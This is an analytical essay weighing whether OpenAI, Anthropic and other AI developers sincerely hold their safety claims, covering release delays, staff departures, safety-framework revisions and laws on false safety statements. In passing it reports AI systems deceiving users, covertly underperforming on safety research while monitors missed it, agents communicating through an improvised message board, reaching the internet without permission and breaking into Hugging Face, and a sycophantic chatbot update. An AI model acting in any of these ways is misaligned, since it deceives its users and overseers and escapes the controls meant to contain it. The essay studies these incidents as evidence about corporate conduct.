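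OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it when it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI could have used its own argument for early release and said it would learn from these faults in real use. Its decision to shelve the model is evidence against the most cynical account, in which safety never affects a launch date.

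OpenAI's delay is only moderate evidence of sincerity, because a model that deceives its users is also a bad product. A company that cared only about money might have held it back too, especially so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. The delay may not have been very expensive either, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If the new model would have raised OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion by 5 per cent, a month's delay would have cost about $208 million. If a reputation for caution added just 0.1 per cent to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that would be worth $852 million. These assumptions are invented, but they suggest that a company planning to go public could afford a short delay for appearances alone, though a year's delay would be much harder to explain that way.

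On November 4, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its GPT-6 Astra model. Employees had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when researchers presented the tasks as safety research and about 16 per cent when they presented them as work on making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and its researchers did not find the exact cause.

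As far as outsiders know, no one forced OpenAI to publish this study, and a purely commercial company would have preferred to keep quiet about a product that does worse work without disclosing it. The findings also weaken OpenAI's assurances that it can monitor its models. The study is therefore better evidence of good faith than general warnings are. But OpenAI found the faults through its own use of the model, so publishing them doesn't show that the company believes in learning from *release*. Outsiders also don't know what else it found but didn't publish.

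Anthropic's most expensive choice was refusing to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance at home or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of serious harm to its reputation and lost customers, however its lawsuits over the designation turn out. The refusal also won the company admirers, and Anthropic may not have expected the government to react so strongly. Still, the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose business over at least one principle. To conclude the same about release decisions, we would need a case where it gave up business to delay a release. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests a test for investors: whether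 the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Nobody knows yet, because Anthropic has been listed for only about two weeks.

### Resignations and dismissals

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, so he kept his career. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier and risked more. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand and he kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused, so his refusal is about as strong a sign of sincerity as an individual can give.

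Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned that September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". If his shares followed the usual schedule at technology companies, where employees receive none until they have stayed a year, he gave up all of them two months before the listing.

All three almost certainly believed what they said, but their departures are much weaker evidence of what the people they left behind believed. Leike said OpenAI had its priorities wrong, but its leaders could have been sincere and mistaken. Coxon vouched for his colleagues, writing that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He reportedly told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere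 but hard to protect while competitors kept moving.

Praise from someone who has just resigned in protest is usually better evidence than praise from a spokesperson. Coxon wanted the public to be frightened, and it helps his case if the builders are frightened too, but he could have given the same warning while calling his former employers liars. He attributes the problem to competition, and his account is fairly strong evidence that people at Anthropic believe in the danger.

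A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for a slowdown of this kind. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three said OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers.

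Balesni said managers had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Korbak said the one reason he was given, verbally and not in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked.

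OpenAI said that the three dismissed employees had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI gave no details in public, but employers often keep quiet about dismissals for legal reasons, so the silence is weak evidence against the company.

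OpenAI told Fortune of a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals to METR, which directly conflicts with Korbak's account. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and there are other possibilities. A manager tired of three outspoken colleagues might have looked harder at their records than at other people's, found real violations, and sincerely believed they were why he dismissed them.

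The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. METR was among the outside assessors that OpenAI brought in that November, so the company has not ended that work, which counts modestly in its favour. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have made safety researchers wary of talking to outsiders. If so, silence from inside OpenAI is weaker evidence that all is well than it was in September.

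### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Brian Chau suspects that warnings about AI are advertising. A broader version of this suspicion is that the companies also use fear to attract investors and to write their own rules. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, made a reasonable case for it. Both companies were preparing for stock-market listings and wanted to influence policy before the midterm elections. Experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The companies had also treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as the careful ones.

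Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

Shoker could be right even if every warning is sincere, since sincere warnings can distract people just as effectively. Sacks's charge, however, holds only if the warnings are insincere, or at least careless about the truth, and the record gives several reasons to doubt that.

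One sign of sincerity is that Sam Altman warned about AI before he had a model to sell. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His statements became less alarming as OpenAI grew. In late 2023 he said he did not think we would all go extinct, and an essay he wrote in September 2024 did not mention the possibility. If fear were mainly a sales technique, he should have used more of it once he had something to sell. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, reports these statements and attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, while allowing that his views may really have changed.

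*Obsolete* also points out that most technology executives do the reverse of what the marketing theory predicts. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of a big one to say outright that AI could threaten humanity's existence. A reader replied that companies have different strategies, so a firm that sells access to closed models may gain if the public thinks powerful AI is too dangerous to give away, while a firm that gives its models away loses. That is a good answer, so other executives' silence is only weak evidence against the theory.

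The costs are harder to explain away. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Trump had already called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax. Alexander argued that OpenAI would not have invented an incident that made it stop training, but promised to "eat crow" if the company had needed to rearrange its computers anyway. An employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant", told *Obsolete* that the founders' concern was usually genuine. This is anonymous hearsay, but it agrees with Coxon, who had no reason to protect the founders.

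There is therefore fairly strong evidence that AI companies, at least OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't simply invent their safety warnings. The evidence that they aren't being opportunistic is much weaker, since someone can believe a warning and still choose to give it in the month before a stock market listing. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. This fits the suspicion that companies support regulation in general but resist specific rules, though they may also have thought it was a bad bill.

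If the fear is sincere, it also makes self-deception about early release more likely. A person who builds AI for a living and thinks it may kill everyone feels plenty of the discomfort that changed people's opinions in the experiments Kunda reviewed. Believing that early release makes AI safer would let her keep both the fear and the job, whereas a cynic who did not fear AI would have no such need to believe it.

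### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is much less evidence about the other large developers. Leaders of Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and Alexander guessed that Hassabis left his name off the July letter for political reasons, not because he disagreed. *Obsolete* cites several people who say that Larry Page, a co-founder of DeepMind's parent company Google, accepts that AI might replace humanity and dismisses efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". If that is accurate, Page does not see the outcome as a danger, so he is not hiding a belief in danger for profit. Neither man's reported views explain why Google DeepMind releases a model when it does.

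Zuckerberg's private and public positions match fairly well. In 2016 he called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2024 he said that nothing the industry would build in the next year came close to posing such a risk. In 2014 he met Musk privately and asked him to tone down his warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving into AI. He was protecting the company's image, but there's no sign that he secretly shared Musk's fears. The record fits sincere scepticism, whether well-founded or convenient. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter and Zuckerberg did not, so the views of one are not a reliable guide to the views of the other.

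Musk has warned about AI for over a decade, and he told the court in April that he was a leading advocate of AI safety. OpenAI answered that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Brockman had applied a version of the costly-signal test in his diary in November 2017, asking why Musk wouldn't risk his own money instead of saving it for Mars if he really thought that AGI would come first and change everything. The question is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Musk was sincere, since he had already given tens of millions of dollars and may have thought that OpenAI would fail. His founding of xAI in 2023 is equally consistent with ordinary ambition and with a sincere belief that he would build AI more safely than his rivals.

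Musk sued OpenAI, so the court obtained OpenAI's diaries and not xAI's. No comparable collection of private papers about AI safety has come out of Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic either. OpenAI's leaders may look more calculating than their competitors only because outsiders can read what they wrote in private.

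## Whether AI companies' safety standards have drifted

An AI company's safety framework is its nearest equivalent to NASA's written limit on O-ring damage. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, and both have changed their rules several times since. Outsiders can use these changes to ask whether a company's beliefs about safety follow the evidence or its incentives. A company that honestly believed its safety claims would relax a rule after learning that a danger was smaller than it had thought, but one that relaxes a rule because a competitor has caught up may be letting its interests decide what counts as safe.

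### The argument that AI companies are drifting

In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies tend to drift towards failure however good their intentions. They compared these companies with NASA, Boeing and the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and described four mechanisms of this drift.

Two of them, production pressure and structural secrecy, are also in Vaughan's account of NASA. Another is false assurance from past success. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows its release, the company takes this as proof that the model and the tests are good, and stricter standards become harder to argue for. Finally, independent oversight erodes, as it did when Boeing's own employees carried out much of the safety certification that the FAA was supposed to oversee.

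False assurance is the most serious of these for the case for early release. A company that releases models in steps learns a lot from the faults its users find. But it also builds up a long record of releases without a disaster, which is much weaker evidence about a more capable model. OpenAI seems aware of this. It wrote in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that past deployments are informative about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may need safeguards before anyone has suffered them.

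The fourth mechanism fits AI less well because there was hardly any independent oversight to erode. Governments have added some since 2023, and California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence of drift. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but we would also expect this from organisations learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test, which they leave for future research. Policy revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events if their standards are drifting. Drift should also make the policies' language more permissive and entrench any provisions about competitors.

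### Seven revisions

The table applies that test on a small scale to the main changes in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since their first versions. Whether a change is "looser" or "tighter" is partly a matter of judgement.

| Revision | Main changes | Direction | Company's reason | Competition at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months, not three; fewer fixed test methods; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly looser | A year's experience; fixed rules led to rushed tests | OpenAI's first reasoning model a month before; Anthropic's next model a week later |
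| Anthropic, March 2025 | More thresholds; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Capabilities do not come in neat levels | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro six days before |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion dropped; clause on rivals added; more on AI that improves itself or escapes control | Mixed | Stronger models, faster releases, more developers, more experience | R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in January; OpenAI's o3 the next day |
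| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks concerned | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause; new risk reports and outside review | Mixed | Unclear thresholds, slow governments, little use in pausing alone | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex the same month |
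| Anthropic, April–July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff see full risk reports; an oversight trust can demand outside review | Mixed | Unclear wording, sensitive information, a growing staff | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by July |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stricter isolation and monitoring of models; framework rewrite under way | Tighter | More dangerous models; the Hugging Face intrusion | Both companies preparing to list their shares |

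The last column is less useful than it looks, because AI companies release models so often that most dates fall close to a release. If important rival releases came at random, once a month on average, 63 per cent of dates would have one in the previous 30 days, and about 86 per cent would have one within 30 days on either side.

Six of the seven revisions loosened something, including the two in which rivals were a main part, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026. Two revisions picked at random would both be among those six 71 per cent of the time (15 of the 21 possible pairs), so the overlap means very little. The revisions are also not independent, since OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some of its new reports paralleled Anthropic's. Anyone who sorts them already knows what happened next, which may bias the sorting. Seven cases from two companies can't establish a trend,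 but the reasons behind individual changes are still informative.

### Rules that change when a model reaches them

Some of the most suspicious changes came when a company's own models were about to reach a limit, not in response to safety information or competitors.

The clearest example is from May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security half of its ASL-3 standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied these stricter safeguards. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to guard against, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason, recorded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that a few employees who might steal it added little. The argument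 is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier, when accepting it would not have made an imminent launch easier.

The timing could be innocent, since people read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it. The same explanation might apply to Anthropic's revisions to its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026, the threshold would have been reached if AI compressed two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant twice as much progress in what AI can do, not twice as much output from researchers. In July, it added that the threshold would not be reached if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other slowdowns kept overall progress constant.

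In both clarifications, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet. Its reason was that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress would not be enough for that. This is consistent, and may well be what the company always meant. However, it had already said in February that ruling out an earlier research threshold for its newest model was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to its public log of updates (Anthropic, 2026).

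The log also contains a small case that resembles NASA's waivers. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months, saying that the short interval had led to rushed tests. A three-day delay hardly matters, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic reported it. But a company that missed a more serious limit could use the same reasoning to conclude that the limit was too strict.

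Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, had a similar worry about OpenAI. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports her view that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on those risks.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework now has two main levels of danger. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might lower its own requirements if another developer released such a model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm what had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce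 the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Gary Marcus said the clause meant that competitive pressure, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, saw a race to the bottom speeding up.

The argument for the clause is good when the danger is misuse. A terrorist needs only one model, so if a rival already offers an unguarded one, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect few people. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose two companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.75 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent if one company eliminates its own risk. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing safeguards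 in such a case. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met, and the question is vague enough to leave plenty of room for motivated reasoning.

The clause ties safety standards to competitors, as Barkett and colleagues would expect under drift. But it is a plan for a situation that may not occur, and OpenAI didn't cite it when it made its practices stricter in August 2026.

Some of the other changes in April 2025 sounded worse than they were. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high" ones. But the original framework (OpenAI, 2023) scored a model's risk with safeguards in place, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could count as medium. Under the new framework, OpenAI measures the danger first and then judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI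 called the old method "flawed", and it probably was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by an outside critic, found the new version clearer and better on the dangers of using models inside the company. The reviewer still thought it wasn't "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that safeguards would work.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that OpenAI had quietly dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose), but he was glad overall to see an update the company had not strictly needed to make.

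Persuasion is a harder case. OpenAI removed it from the framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which could be a reasonable revision. But OpenAI did not cite new evidence that AI had become less persuasive or persuasion less harmful.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The framework sets out tiers for four risks. One of them is "harmful manipulation", which is also one of the four risks that the European code of practice tells developers to assess. The subject therefore returned to a formal OpenAI framework when the law changed. This is a little like Philip Morris admitting that nicotine is addictive after the legal consequences of denying it had changed, except that OpenAI never denied that persuasion could be dangerous.

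### The pause that Anthropic gave up

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with narrower ones. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, but only for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

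In return, Anthropic promised to report regularly on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and to set public goals and grade itself on them. These promises have some substance. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal nearly three months early, in October 2026, by building an automated system to search for ways around its biological weapons safeguards and comparing the system's findings with those of outside hackers.

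Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company to provide alone.

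The ambiguity is relevant to safety, but it does not support dropping the pause. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous normally has reason to be more cautious, and Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards in such cases. The case for dropping the pause depends mainly on what other companies would do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost, an Indian news site.

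This counts as drift under the proposed test, but the test is too crude here because competition can also be evidence. Whether a pause by one company makes the world safer depends partly on whether its rivals would carry on, so even someone with no stake in the matter would want to know that.

Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. The July 2026 version of its policy still said that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Governments' failure to act was new, and it is a fair reason to reconsider a plan that relied on them. But Anthropic was also getting closer to needing the expensive safeguards, which gave it a motive to find the argument about rivals more convincing than before. An October 2024 footnote had already allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. By 2026 the behaviour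 of rivals was central to the whole policy. This is the closest match in either company's record to the prediction that provisions about competitors become entrenched.

Anthropic's change is still a poor match for what Vaughan found at NASA, where people hardly noticed how far their standards had moved. Anthropic announced the change and defended it at length. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. They may be right, but a company can openly break a promise for reasons it believes.

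### Two releases of GPT-4o

A company could also keep strict rules but rush the tests they require. In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had given safety staff about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper.

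OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said they were completed, but that squeezing them into so little time was not the best way to do it.

A week may have been enough, since GPT-4o was not capable of anything catastrophic. But the party invitations suggest that people expected the tests to confirm a decision already made, and a safety review run that way is unlikely to correct anyone's bias. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now often had days for work that once took months. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Its new framework that month also called for automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. Faster tests might be just as good, but short testing schedules like the one that had embarrassed OpenAI a year earlier were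 becoming more normal.

The second decision was to release an update to the same model, GPT-4o, on April 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it sometimes endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger or encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an unusually frank explanation.

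The update had done well on automated tests, and users who tried it in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, so it had no measurement to back up their concern. It gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

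Roger Boisjoly had a similar difficulty the night before the Challenger launch, when he could not quantify his concern. Requiring numbers favours release if the company measures what users like but not what worries its testers. OpenAI had made this worse by training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main influence that had kept sycophancy in check. Still, it would be unfair to call the decision cynical, because testers often find something odd about a new model, and a company that stopped for every vague impression would release very little.

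Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The company learned from the episode, and the change goes against its commercial interest. OpenAI could also cite the episode as evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss. But some of its own testers had noticed this fault before release, so part of the lesson was that the company should have listened to them then.

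### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to its own technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI wrote in August that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

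OpenAI's decisions in May and June are a better test of whether it follows the evidence than the stricter rules it announced after the intrusion. Nobody outside the company knew about the warnings then, so OpenAI had new evidence but no new incentive to act on it, and it let the test continue. By August the incident was public and Alabama's attorney general was about to subpoena the company, so even a cynic would have tightened security.

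That does not show its leaders ignored a known danger, because on-call staff made the decision in June. If those staff didn't know what the other team had seen in May, this was structural secrecy. If they did know, they had met the same anomaly twice and accepted it, which is closer to what NASA's engineers did with the O-rings.

It may also have been an ordinary security failure. Security staff see many alerts, and most turn out to be harmless. If one alert in 200 precedes a serious intrusion, someone who dismisses every alert will be right 99.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools. That was a mistake about where the danger lay, not a relaxation of an existing standard. But this explanation overlaps with drifting standards, because staff who see a long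 series of harmless alerts tend to start ignoring them.

Under the new rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. In June, work continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. The change is expensive, because the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the intrusion. This is curious, because saying they were might have helped show that the company learns from evidence.

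### Rules too vague to break

Another explanation is that the standards are immature. Companies wrote them before anyone knew how to measure the dangers, so the standards may have been too vague for anyone to drift from them.

In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to receive that rating. Critics said that OpenAI's framework therefore required protections against the model misbehaving when used on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which the model had not demonstrated. The framework's wording seems to favour the critics, because the phrase appears in a description of the risk and the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. But OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't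 work independently for long is less likely to do much damage on its own.

The July intrusion led to a dispute over whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's framework had said that the company would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached it, but noted that the definition refers to security flaws "of all severity levels" and that the ones used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), but said that it was conducting a thorough review.

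On August 7 OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might be Critical, and it confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. Between those dates it paused much of its work on Astra and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but it let some Astra training continue under stricter security requirements. Whether this counts as halting development depends on whether those requirements were the safeguards the framework called for, and OpenAI judged that too. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI also disputed a Financial Times report that in July it had disbanded the team responsible for assessing such risks, saying that the team remained.

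Vague rules make it harder to accuse a company of drift, but they also make motivated reasoning easier, since almost any decision can seem to comply. In one less vague sentence of its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after it determined that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI had not promised to finish the update in time, and Astra may have improved faster than anyone predicted. But OpenAI had seen the need for new rules sixteen months earlier, and it released several more models before it wrote them.

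## What changes in law, blame and remedies if the belief is sincere

A company can break the law by making a false safety claim even if everyone who works there believed it. How much sincerity helps depends on which law applies, and the laws written specifically for AI companies are so new that courts have had little chance to interpret them.

### What the law asks about a speaker's belief

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the largest AI models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so good faith alone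 would not protect an executive who sincerely thought a model was safe because she had explained away one bad test result after another.

The rule is narrow. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model's escape from control. The rule would not cover a false assurance that a chatbot doesn't flatter its users. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes at its current revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and had no exception for honest and reasonable mistakes, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

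New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its original version barred developers only from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in their safety documents, according to the National Law Review. A developer that believed its own false reassurance would not have violated that rule. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which the governor signed in March 2026, replaced that wording with California's ban and exception, so a sincere belief will no longer protect a developer if it is unreasonable. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

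Companies that sell shares to the public face a different test, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) set out in a case about Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. Omnicare had told investors in 2005 that "we believe" its contracts with drug suppliers and healthcare providers complied with the law. The federal government later alleged that it had taken kickbacks, and investors sued (Los Angeles Times, 2015). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere statement of pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if it turns out to be wrong. But the Court held that anyone who says "we believe" without holding the belief has made a false statement, because they have asserted that they hold it.

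An honest opinion can also mislead investors because of what it leaves out. In Kagan's example, investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" may assume that the company consulted a lawyer, and the statement can be misleading if it didn't. But the company need not disclose every contrary fact, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer whom six senior colleagues overruled. This rule seems sensible for legal advice but rather lenient for AI, where a junior employee may have spent the most time with the model.

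Belief matters least in consumer-protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, whether or not the seller meant to. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. These rules mainly protect customers, but a dangerous model could hurt people who have never used it. New York's consumer-protection act, as published by the State Senate, partly addresses this by counting substantial injuries to people who are not consumers.

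Some laws punish only people who knew the truth, which gives people a reason to avoid learning it. Courts respond by treating wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case about a copied deep fryer, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The company that copied the fryer had asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the design was copied. An AI company would be doing something similar if it suspected a dangerous fault and asked outside experts to test the model without mentioning the failures its own staff had seen.

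Wilful blindness requires a belief that the danger is probable, so it does not cover an executive who has fully convinced herself otherwise, and her defence gets stronger the more thoroughly she has deceived herself.

### "We believe this model is safe to release"

Suppose an executive publishes that sentence, using "safe" to mean safe from catastrophe, about a model that carries a serious risk of catastrophe. The likely outcome depends on how she arrived at the claim.

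| Rule | She does not believe it | She believes it but skipped obvious tests | She believes it after explaining away bad results | She believes it on good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Violation | Probably a violation | Violation if her reading of the results was unreasonable | Excused |
| Share prospectus, after Omnicare | Liable | Liable if investors would assume she had run them | Liable only if the results contradict what investors would assume | Not liable |
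| Consumer protection | Violation | Violation, for lack of a reasonable basis | Probably a violation | Possible violation, since intent is not required |
| Ban on knowing falsehoods, including wilful blindness | Violation | Violation only if she suspected the danger and avoided the tests on purpose | Probably no violation | No violation |

All of these rules cover the liar, although some would require proof of what she believed. They differ most in how they treat the executive who explained away bad results, as we would expect someone engaged in motivated reasoning to do. Under SB 53, the attorney general could win by showing that no reasonable person would have read the results as she did, without proving anything about her state of mind.

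Saying "we believe" might still help her in California. If the state's courts adopted the reasoning in Omnicare, they could decide that a sincere opinion is not false, and the attorney general would then have to show that it was misleading. The law's reasonableness requirement suggests that the legislature wanted more than sincerity, but the question is open.

Probably none of these rules covers the general claim that early release makes AI safer, because it is an opinion about policy with respectable arguments behind it. The claim "We release early *because* it is safer" is more open to legal challenge. It describes how the company manages risk, and it could be materially false if internal records showed that the company chose its launch dates for other reasons.

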